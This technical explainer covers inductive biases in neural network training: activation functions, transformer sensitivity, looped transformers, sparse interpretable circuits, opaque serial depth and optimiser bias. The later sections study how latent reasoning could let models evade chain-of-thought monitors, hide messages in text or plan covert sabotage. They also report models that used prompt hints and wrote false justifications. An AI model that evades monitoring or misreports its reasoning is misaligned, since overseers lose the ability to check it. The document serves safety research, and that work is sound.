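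The method also needs data that a developer may not have. To favour the photograph, Teney and colleagues used labelled collages in which the digit no longer predicted the label. Someone with enough of these collages could add them to the training data and remove the ambiguity directly. A learned activation function is more useful if it also works on tasks that lack such data, but the evidence for this is mixed. On 22 small algorithmic tasks, such as addition modulo 27, a single function learned on all of them averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. But when networks had to predict a class number directly from an image, the function learned on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy on MNIST from 76.7% to 57.6%.

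The useful amount of simplicity bias depended on the task. For ordinary image classification, learned activation functions improved little on ReLU, and those that started as ReLU ended up close to GeLU, a widely used smooth variant. On 16 datasets of tabular data, where a small change in one column can change the answer abruptly, learned activation functions closed the performance gap between neural networks and decision trees.

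The nested loops take a lot of compute, and Teney and colleagues did not try them on large models. A developer can instead adjust a single number in a larger model, as Chang and colleagues did when they smoothed ResNets and rescaled layer normalisation in vision transformers. They found that vision transformers generally needed less of a push towards simplicity than ResNets, and sometimes performed best with a push towards complexity.

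### What transformers do with a single changed token

Transformers have a default preference of their own. They favour functions whose output seldom changes when one token changes, a token being the word or word fragment that the model reads as a unit. Theorists study this with strings of bits. The sensitivity of a function f at a string x is

s(x, f) = number of positions i at which flipping bit i changes f(x)

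The table applies this to all 32 five-bit strings for three example functions from *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026).

| Function | Output is 1 when | Average sensitivity | Strings with sensitivity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | The number of ones is even | 5 | 0 |
| MAJORITY | There are more ones than zeros | 1.875 | 12 |
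| FIRST | The first bit is 1 | 1 | 0 |

MAJORITY is sensitive only when the count is close. Flipping any of the ones in 11100 changes the output, but no single flip in 11111 does.

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) finds that, with random weights, transformers are much more skewed towards functions of low sensitivity than LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one token at a time. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) explains this by showing that, for long inputs, a transformer can fit a sensitive function only at a sharp minimum, where a slight change to the weights raises the loss steeply.

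Kövér and colleagues prove a related result: for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function that has many strings of low sensitivity. PARITY and FIRST have no strings of sensitivity zero, so the weight settings that compute them at every length occupy zero volume in weight space. FIRST is the more surprising case because its average sensitivity is only 1. The zero-volume result does not apply to MAJORITY, and in their experiments transformers learned it reliably.

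Zero volume alone does not stop gradient descent from learning a function, though Kövér and colleagues call such functions unlearnable. The perfect fits of the two-weight model form a line, which a random draw would almost surely miss, but gradient descent reaches it every time. The link to training therefore rests more on their experiments, in which the skew towards low sensitivity persisted after training. The theorem also does not prevent a transformer from reading the first bit of a short input.

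Functions with low sensitivity are more robust to noise in their input. If each bit flips with probability p, the chance that a function's output changes is at most p times its average sensitivity. With p = 0.01, this bound is 1% for FIRST but an uninformative 100% for PARITY on 100 bits. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites a finding by Vasudeva and colleagues that lower sensitivity is also associated with better robustness on inputs other than bit strings.

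However, the same preference can lead a transformer to the wrong rule if its training inputs contain errors. Suppose the correct rule outputs 1 only for the string 111, but each bit flips with probability 1/4 before it reaches the network. A received 111 was originally 111 with probability only 0.75³, or about 0.42, so the best guess is 0. The best guess for every other string is also 0. The rule that scores best on the noisy data therefore always outputs 0, which is wrong for 111 when the data are clean.

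Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, trained networks on noisy strings with correct labels and tested them on clean ones. Transformers did well when the target was the majority of a few chosen bits, and with modest noise the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs. But for an odd number of bits, the majority rule is also the best rule for noisy data, so a network that learns to fit the noisy data well will also do well on clean strings. On random functions of a few bits, transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy validation data but still typically failed on clean strings, so the failure could not be detected from validation accuracy.

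Peters and colleagues also designed a test in which a wrong solution was about as accurate on noisy data as the true rule. They report that transformers avoided the wrong solution after a penalty on high-sensitivity solutions was added. This is puzzling, because such a penalty would seem to reinforce transformers' default preference for low-sensitivity solutions. A developer who tries this penalty should measure sensitivity before and after adding it.

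*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* points out that a preference for low sensitivity helps only if the real task has low sensitivity. Following instructions can require high sensitivity, because adding the word "not" should reverse what an assistant does.

### Repeating layers and mixing neighbouring tokens

Extra computation steps can overcome transformers' preference for low-sensitivity functions. To find the parity of 100 bits, a model can keep a running answer and update it one bit at a time. Each update depends on two bits, so its sensitivity is 2 rather than 100. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* reports that the difficulty disappears when the number of steps grows with the length of the input.

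A looped transformer performs more steps of computation by applying the same layers repeatedly. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) gives the example of four ordinary layers, a block of four layers that runs four times, and four more ordinary layers. The input passes through 24 layers, but the model stores weights for only 12. Looping lets a model repeat an operation without extra weights, much as convolution lets it apply one pattern detector everywhere in an image. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) suggests that this should help with questions that need several facts in succession, because the model can reuse the layers that found the first fact to find the next.

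Looping has drawbacks, which Saunshi and colleagues measured by training language models on 250 billion tokens. According to *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), their looped models leaned more towards reasoning than ordinary models of the same effective depth, but they memorised less and had worse perplexity. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), Saunshi and colleagues also tried a softer version of looping, in which each layer keeps its own weights but a penalty encourages corresponding layers in successive blocks to be similar. With a penalty strength of 10 and blocks of four layers, the corresponding layers became very similar, and the trade-off between reasoning and recalling facts improved.

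Looping doesn't determine what a model computes on each pass, because the weights stay the same but the internal state entering them changes. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) demonstrates this by freezing a looped model and training one extra linear layer, which selects a different operation by altering the state between passes. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes earlier results on problems unlike those in training as mixed, since even stable looped models can fail on them.

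Another modification makes it cheaper to combine neighbouring tokens. Attention can fetch information from anywhere in a text, but an ordinary transformer has to use it even to find out what the previous token was. A Canon layer supplies this directly. For each component h of the model's internal state at position t, it computes

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

with the same four weights at every position. This is a convolution along the text. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested it on artificial tasks that isolate one skill each. In one of them, the model has to follow a chain of links for a given number of steps without writing anything down. Canon layers increased the depth of reasoning that transformers could manage two- to fourfold.

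In ordinary pre-training, the gains are smaller but consistent. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained transformers of 1.3 to 8 billion weights on one or two trillion tokens. In all four combinations of model size and data, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them on an average of 13 benchmarks. At 8 billion weights, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, rose from 60.6 to 62.4. The Canon model also needed about 30% fewer tokens to reach the same MMLU score, while each training step took only 2.1–3.3% longer. The Canon models also used a reduced form of position encoding, the signal that marks each token's place in the sequence, so some of the gain may not come from the Canon layers.

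The new bias did not produce reasoning that the models had not learned from the data. In one test, three statements gave people's birth years, and three more each said that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. The model had to give the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. The transformers with 8 billion weights were right about 50% of the time, and they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. Allen-Zhu recommends including such examples in the pre-training data early on.

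These experiments also found a weakness that standard benchmarks had not revealed in models that replace attention with a fixed-size running memory to process long texts with less computation. These models matched or beat transformers on the benchmark average, but they could not reliably retrieve a birth year from 500 tokens of text.

### Making the result open to inspection

An architecture can also restrict how a network reaches its answer, so that people can see which features it uses. In an ordinary transformer, each unit connects to many others and takes part in many unrelated computations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which almost every weight is zero. After each optimiser step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer entries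 as training went on, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a model can't easily spread one concept over many units.

The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of units and connections that could still do it. They left a unit out by fixing it at its average value, so that it carried no information about the input. At equal pre-training loss, circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary dense models. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, which is good evidence that the model uses it.

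The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (points where the model reads, writes or processes a value) and nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark.

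A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an open-bracket detector over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. Knowing this, we can predict how the model will fail. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. One open bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the threshold separates flat lists from nested ones. But in a nested list of 40 tokens, two open brackets average only 0.05, so the model should close the list as if it were flat. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model did make errors on long lists, and on flat lists preceded by a comment containing an unmatched bracket. Dense models of similar capability also made errors on long lists.

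This improves on testing alone, because the circuit showed which inputs would reveal the problem. However, sparsity did not stop the model from learning to use the average number of brackets as a shortcut, even though it is a poor substitute for the depth of a list.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Making a model sparser at a fixed total size makes it easier to interpret but worsens its predictions. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

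The circuits explained by hand were also favourable cases, because they came from three tasks chosen for their apparent simplicity. Each circuit took about a researcher-day of work. In more complex tasks, concepts still spread over several units. However, a follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in a dense model.

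Gao and colleagues hope to use sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the internal values of each into those of the other. When they changed the quotation-mark value in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. They suggest doing this for a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, which might keep the computation manageable. So far they have demonstrated the method only on two very simple coding tasks.

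### Deciding whether to change the architecture

Before changing an architecture, the developer has to decide which feature the network should use and find inputs on which that feature and the competing one predict different outputs. This is easy for colour and shape. It is much harder for an assistant that should do what the user needs and not merely what a supervisor will approve, because someone has to construct cases in which the two differ and know the right answer in each.

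The developer can then ask whether any architecture expresses the preference. If colour should never matter, the developer can convert every image to greyscale before it enters the network, so that no weight setting can recover the colour. This doesn't ensure that the network learns shape. When Scimeca and colleagues left colour out, their networks learned scale, so the developer has to repeat the test with the remaining cues. If the wanted feature is more complex than its rival, as the photographs were in the collages, a different activation function may help for part of the training run. But none of the architectures described here makes "what the user needs" easier to learn than "what the supervisor will approve". They act on position, smoothness, repetition and the number of connections, and nobody has shown that the two goals differ reliably in any of these.

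If a suitable architecture exists, the developer can measure how it affects performance by training both versions on the same data with the same computing budget, tuning each separately, and comparing them on the main task and on the conflicting inputs. Using greyscale images does no harm if colour is irrelevant, but it would ruin a system for sorting ripe fruit. Small trial runs may not settle the matter, because Allen-Zhu found that with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, chance differences between runs could move benchmark accuracy by 2–4%, which is more than Canon layers added to the benchmark average in the larger experiments. The comparison should also run for as long as the real training will, since the network in the collage experiment switched from favouring the digits to favouring the photographs, and then back again.

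## Choosing an architecture that keeps reasoning readable

Weight-sparse transformers make the computation inside a network easier to inspect, but they take a lot of compute. A developer can instead choose an architecture that cannot do long chains of reasoning without writing them out as text. Many current language models already reason this way, and AI companies use monitors to check the text for signs of misbehaviour. Some newer architectures weaken this safeguard by letting a model continue its reasoning in internal values that people can't read.

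### Why transformers write out their working

A transformer produces one token at a time. For each token, it passes values up through a fixed number of layers, and the top layer determines the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Attention lets a layer use results from earlier positions in the text, but only those from the layer below. Layer 5 can use what layer 4 computed for earlier tokens, but nothing from layer 6 or above. Each step therefore moves the computation up a layer, so a model with 100 layers can take at most 100 steps in a row without producing a token, however long the text is. Frontier models probably have about 100 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*.

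In a 100-layer model, information from the last layer can return to the first only through a token. After choosing the next token, the model reads it in at the first layer, and another 100 layers of computation can build on it. The text that a model writes before its answer is its chain of thought, which Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares to jotting down your working in a hard maths problem. With a 1,000-token chain of thought, the model can perform up to 100,000 layers of computation in sequence, but the computation has to pass through a readable token every 100 layers.

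A token holds far less information than a model's internal state. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so each token carries at most 18 bits. Its internal state at one position is 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, about a thousand times as much. This gives developers a reason to pass on the internal state directly. COCONUT, a method from Meta, feeds the final hidden state (the values at the top of the network) back into the first layer instead of a token. This is called latent reasoning, and its unreadable intermediate results are nicknamed "neuralese".

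Looped transformers also feed hidden states back, but only in the steps between producing one token and producing the next. Developers usually choose them to save computing power. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, mentions studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50–90% less of it.

### Counting the hidden steps

Counting layers is a crude way to compare these architectures, because it isn't clear what counts as one layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure based on circuits. A circuit breaks a computation into simple operations, which either combine two numbers (by adding or multiplying them, for example) or apply a function such as ReLU to one number. Its depth is the number of operations on the longest path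 from input to output. Adding four numbers takes three additions but has a depth of only 2, because a computer can add two pairs at the same time and then combine the results. Adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

The depth of a network that computes a function f is

Depth(f) = the smallest possible longest path, over all circuits that compute f

The size of the circuit may grow only polynomially with the number of weights, which rules out an enormous table that lists the answer to every possible input. The researcher then marks the points in the computation that people can read, such as tokens. For each readable point u, let fᵤ be the function that computes u from the nearest readable points before it. Then

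opaque serial depth = the largest Depth(fᵤ) over all readable points u

For example, a model might have three layers of four ReLU units. Each unit multiplies the four values from the layer below by its weights (depth 1), adds the results (depth 2) and applies ReLU (depth 1). Each layer therefore has a depth of 4, and a pass through the model has a depth of 12. For simplicity, we assume that turning values into a token and back takes no operations. If the model runs ten times in a row, its opaque serial depth depends on what each pass sends to the next.

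| What each pass hands to the next | Total depth | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| A readable token | 120 | 12 |
| The four values from the top layer | 120 | 120 |
| The four values, except for a readable token after the fifth pass | 120 | 60 |
| The four values and a readable token together | 120 | 120 |

In the last row, the model writes text at every pass, but this doesn't lower the depth because the computation can still bypass the text.

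All these figures are upper bounds, since a shallower circuit might compute the same function. Without ReLU, for instance, ten passes would amount to multiplying by a single matrix, which has a depth of 3. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of 9 for a similar network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units and one output. Its true depth under their rules is 1, because the whole network computes a piecewise linear function of one number, which they allow as a single operation. Finding the true depth of a large network is generally intractable, so the figures for real models are upper bounds too.

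For Gemma 3 1B, their bound is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the maximum length of 32,768 tokens, the bound is 4,490. Doubling the length adds only 8. The largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion weights, has a bound of 11,662. If Gemma 3 1B passed its hidden state from step to step for 1,000 steps instead of writing tokens, its bound would rise to roughly 4.5 million.

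Brown-Cohen and colleagues also work out how the bound grows for other architectures. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, R the number of reasoning steps and D the number of values in the internal state.

| Architecture | Longest stretch without readable text | Bound grows in proportion to |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | One pass | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, with a hidden state that runs from token to token | The whole text | (L + T) × log D |
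| Latent reasoning, as in COCONUT | All the reasoning steps | L × R × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory that persists between conversations | Unlimited | No bound |

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable, and "readable" has no precise definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a point's contents alone, or whether training pushed those contents towards human language. Written reasoning does well on the second test because pre-training teaches models to imitate human text. Heavy reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers however it reaches them, could weaken this effect.

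### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma, an open model that Google DeepMind released in 2026, shows how much this judgement matters. It starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and revises them all together, up to 48 times, then adds the finished canvas to the text and starts another. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, an average of the representations of all the tokens it might put there, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, the average is 0.6 × cat + 0.4 × dog, but the canvas shows only one of the words.

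*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) uses texts of 256,000 tokens to compare DiffusionGemma with the ordinary Gemma 4 model from which Google adapted it.

| Model | Bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between revisions are unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between revisions are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |

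The highest figure is based on all 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make the depth about a third as large.

To find out whether the states are readable, Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the mixtures by keeping only the tokens with a probability above 3% and giving all the others the same low value. Scores on coding, maths and science benchmarks did not fall. In responses to 800 user prompts, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled the final token at the same position or a nearby one, even in the earliest revisions. The mixtures therefore mostly contained guesses about the text the model was about to write.

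They also tested monitorability, how well someone reading a model's output can work out specified facts about its behaviour, such as whether a change to the prompt influenced it. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 did about equally well. However, the responses in these tests covered many canvases, and each finished canvas is ordinary text that the next one builds on. Reasoning within a single canvas might be harder to monitor.

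In one of their case studies, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". Sometimes the model wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms, and then overwrote it with "Gold". The finished text then lacked a value the model had used, though the intermediate canvases, if saved, would still contain it.

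Engels and colleagues do not extend their reassuring result to future latent-reasoning models. DiffusionGemma builds its mixtures from the representations of readable tokens, which keeps them close to language. A model that passed on its hidden state directly would lack this constraint. Extensive reinforcement learning might make even these mixtures harder to read, and larger canvases would leave room for more reasoning between finished stretches of text. They also concede that the result for DiffusionGemma is not conclusive, because someone who labels a state readable may mistake deceptive reasoning for something harmless.

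### A measure to compute before training

Tests like these require a trained model, so a developer can run them only after paying for the training. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, offer a version of the measure called NLS depth. A developer can calculate it before training from the architecture, the training plan and the intended use.

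Their main change is to define readable points by origin. A point counts as readable only if pre-training taught the model to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images. The model must also be able to output only tokens there that got their meaning from pre-training, and nobody may have altered it to treat those tokens as some other kind of data. Without these conditions, a developer could train a model to pack its hidden state into long passages of English and unpack them at the next step, and this would count as reasoning in text.

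Training must not send gradients back through these points either. Ordinary models meet this condition because choosing a token blocks the gradient. If the gradient could pass, training would adjust the values passed through these points to be useful to the next step, and nothing would keep them meaningful to people.

By this standard DiffusionGemma has high depth because its mixtures are not tokens from pre-training, whatever they turn out to contain. That is a reasonable way to treat a new architecture before anyone has trained it. But the standard can also be too lenient, because a model's NLS depth stays the same even if reinforcement learning turns its written reasoning into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation so that depth can be calculated before training starts.

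They also count operations differently. Any function of two 32-bit numbers is a single operation, so ReLU(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂) with fixed weights has a depth of 1, compared with 3 under the rules of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Gemma 3 1B has 22 layers whose attention covers the last 512 tokens and four whose attention covers the whole text. In each of the 22 layers, attention contributes a depth of 45 and the rest of the layer 28, for a total of 73. Most of this comes from adding up long lists of numbers. Attending to 32,768 tokens, which is 64 times as many, adds log₂ 64 = 6, so the other four layers have a depth of 79 each. Producing the token adds 32:

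22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

This is less than half the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated for the same model, so comparisons between models only make sense under the same rules. For standard transformers, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the number of values in the internal state and S the length of the text, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B it gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Doubling d adds only 4 per layer, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth.

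Depth has grown slowly among open-weight models, which anyone can download. It rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights used per token, so a model that uses 16 times as many weights is about twice as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to double every three to four years. Among open-weight models with written reasoning, they found none with a depth above 17,000.

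They can use this trend to estimate how much a change of architecture matters. Running every layer twice before each token doubles the depth, which matches three to four years of growth, and a thousand steps of latent reasoning multiply the depth by a thousand. A looped model isn't necessarily deeper than an ordinary one, though, since 60 layers that run twice have about the same depth as 120 that run once. Small details can also matter. In one proposed looped design, the first loop for a new token can read what the last loop computed for earlier tokens. The computation can then return to the bottom layers without passing through text, so the depth grows with every token.

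Other hidden states add much less depth. Mamba, which replaces attention with a running memory, is only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer, because a fairly shallow circuit can compute many of its memory updates at once. It is less clear how depth is affected in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that these models have lower depth, but their example had 28 layers and the Gemma 3 model they compared it with has 48, which could explain the difference. Engels and colleagues report a higher bound on depth for the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 (21,235) than for the larger version without experts (13,750).

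NLS depth can also give false alarms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores unusually high because each of its layers repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers. This rescaling takes many steps in a row, but uses no learned weights and can't hide reasoning. Leaving it out shortens the longest path by 25%. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and suggest that developers justify such exceptions case by case.

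They propose that AI developers track and report the NLS depth of their models. A company that wants to keep its architecture secret could report the depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculated the same way. They would also like companies to disclose whether they train models on the outputs of high-depth models, because this training might pass on skills such as hiding messages in text.

OpenAI has already made a rough statement of this kind. After reports that part of GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders can't work out the actual depth from this. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it.

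### Whether the text can be trusted

The case for low depth is that the most worrying plans, such as a covert attempt to sabotage a company's research, probably require many sequential reasoning steps. If those steps don't fit into one forward pass, some of them have to appear in the text, where a monitor might notice them. The architecture sets a hard limit on how many sequential steps fit into a pass, whereas a penalty on computation time would only discourage long computations.

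However, nobody knows how much planning a model can do within a depth of several thousand, and that amount can increase even if the depth stays the same. Engels and colleagues cite evidence that recent models increasingly combine several facts in a single pass, and a developer can also train a model to do in one pass what it used to write out in several steps. A developer who relies on low depth should therefore also test what the model can do without writing out intermediate steps.

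Low depth gives even less protection against behaviour that takes little reasoning. A model can pick up a hint about the answer from the prompt within a single pass, then write a derivation that never mentions it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment from April 2025 in which Anthropic researchers gave two models such hints. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers suggested by the hints, the models often wrote false justifications. DeepSeek R1 is a transformer that reasons in ordinary text, so low depth did not make its reasoning faithful.

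Those percentages may make written reasoning look worse than it is. Exame also describes work by Zaman and Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. This is a fair objection to counting how often models mention the hint, but the false justifications are still a problem.

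A model could also hide a message in innocent-looking text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers can in principle do this undetectably, and expect that fine-tuning a model to do it would eventually work. One check is to paraphrase the written reasoning before the model continues from it. If the model relied only on what the words mean to people, its performance should stay about the same. A drop could indicate a hidden message, but unfamiliar phrasing can also cause one.

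OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It is unclear how much the architecture contributed. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, sees no evidence that looping caused the decline, and argues that more capable models write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. The Russian business magazine Инк describes an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra that found several causes, including architecture, training methods, efforts to save computing power and greater capability.

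Even without a new architecture, the cost of computing power makes readable reasoning hard to keep. Earlier OpenAI work found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power, which the developer pays for every time someone uses it.

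## Setting the optimiser and the penalties on weights

Changing the architecture of a trained model usually means training it again from scratch, but a developer can choose a new optimiser and new penalties on weights each time they fine-tune it. Whether these choices favour the solution the developer wants depends heavily on the data.

### How optimisers measure a step

The gradient describes the loss only near the current weights, so an optimiser has to limit the size of each step. For a weight matrix with gradient G, the step that lowers the loss fastest is the D that solves

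minimise ⟨G, D⟩ subject to size(D) ≤ η

where ⟨G, D⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The answer depends on how we measure size. If size is the square root of the sum of squared entries, D points straight against the gradient, as in SGD. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes two other optimisers in the same way. For Adam, size is the largest entry, so every weight moves by the same amount and only the sign of its gradient matters. For Muon, a recent optimiser for weight matrices, size is the largest singular value. If G = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values, Muon's step is −ηUVᵀ, which stretches all of the gradient's directions equally.

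These versions are idealised, but they show how the solutions differ. Suppose a model has a 2 × 2 weight matrix W and predicts ⟨X, W⟩. In its only training example, X has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the target is 10. The weights start at zero, and the step size shrinks so that training converges. The gradient is always a multiple of X, so each optimiser moves the weights in one direction until the prediction reaches 10.

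| Optimiser | What it limits | Rows of the final weights | Prediction on an input with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Sum of squared entries | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 2 |
| Adam, idealised | Largest entry | (1.67, 1.67) and (1.67, 1.67) | 3.33 |
| Muon, idealised | Largest singular value | (2.5, 0) and (0, 2.5) | 0 |

Each optimiser finds the perfect fit with the smallest weights, but the measure of size depends on the optimiser. In the two-weight model, Adam starting from zero ends at (1.67, 1.67), the solution that previously required a shared weight. The gradient for w₂ is always twice the gradient for w₁, but Adam divides each gradient by its own recent size, so both weights change by the same amount. Muon still ends at (1, 2), because a matrix with one row has only one singular value.

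A developer can also choose a point between SGD and Adam. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, study the update

step = −η × m / (v + ε)ᵖ

where m is a running average of a weight's gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant. With p = 0 this is close to SGD, and with p = ½ it is close to Adam. In the two-weight model, p = ¼ leads to about (1.31, 1.85).

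Zhang and colleagues compared settings at equal training loss to avoid mistaking faster progress for a different bias. This largely removed the effect of the step size, but p still affected how the updates were distributed across the network. On a standard image task, a higher p reduced the loss on most images but could increase it on the hardest ones, which an average would hide. However, Das and colleagues found that the step size affected how strongly test accuracy depended on the starting weights.

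In classification, an optimiser's measure of size also affects which margin it favours. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves that each optimiser is biased towards KKT points of the margin problem for its own measure. The proof assumes a shrinking step size and, for Adam, leaves out ε.

In practice, developers run an approximate version of Muon because computing UVᵀ exactly takes a lot of compute. This version divides the gradient by its overall size plus ε = 10⁻⁷, then applies a polynomial five times to make the singular values roughly equal. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that, in linear classification with separable classes, this version ends up with the same margin as gradient descent. As the loss approaches zero, the gradient becomes far smaller than ε, so Muon divides by a nearly constant number. For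 such small inputs, applying the polynomial five times multiplies by a constant of about 485, so Muon's step is a multiple of the gradient.

This result probably has little bearing on real training runs, because it describes the limit of endless training with very small steps. With the usual settings, no momentum and training inputs of size 1, the condition for the logistic loss requires a step size below one billionth. But the result shows that a small constant, which developers add only to avoid dividing by zero, can change the bias. Wu and colleagues also show that removing the constant does not reliably restore Muon's idealised preference, because training can then settle in a direction that maximises neither margin.

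### Choosing an optimiser for the solution it finds

Researchers mostly judge optimisers by how quickly they lower the loss. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers should also design and choose them for the solutions they find. Neural networks have many minima, and different optimisers take different paths to them. The optimiser therefore affects both how quickly a network trains and which functions it can learn, out of all those its architecture can represent.

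To test whether the optimiser affects how much a network forgets, researchers trained small networks on three versions of the MNIST digits in turn, each with the pixels scrambled differently. They compared SGD, AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay) and Shampoo, which takes into account how a change in one weight affects the gradients of others. They tuned each optimiser separately, started all three from the same weights, and averaged the results over ten seeds. Networks trained with Shampoo did best across the three versions because they forgot less of the earlier ones. Their internal representations also occupied fewer dimensions.

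In another test, a network learned the digits two at a time, starting with 0 and 1, without returning to earlier pairs. With Adam it ended up accurate only on the last pair, even when the step size was lowered, whereas with Shampoo it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. A developer who wants a model to keep its safety training during later fine-tuning faces a similar problem, but small digit classifiers are weak evidence about how a language model would behave.

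An optimiser can also favour sparse solutions, in which most weights are close to zero. Pascanu and colleagues propose multiplying each weight's gradient by |w|^β, so that small weights barely move unless they are needed to reduce the loss. In the two-weight model with β = 1, very small steps from (0.01, 0.01) lead to about (0.16, 2.42). This matches the earlier result of replacing the weights with differences of squares, with the u's and v's starting at 0.1. Pascanu and colleagues base their proposal on an existing method that similarly rewrites the weights, and did not test the proposal in a new experiment.

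A developer who can get the same effect by rewriting the model may not need a new optimiser. Pascanu and colleagues accept this point but reply that people who fine-tune a large pre-trained model often cannot change its architecture, though they can choose how to train it. Deciding which bias to build in is harder. Sparsity and slow forgetting are easy to measure, but neither ensures that a model has learned what its users need.

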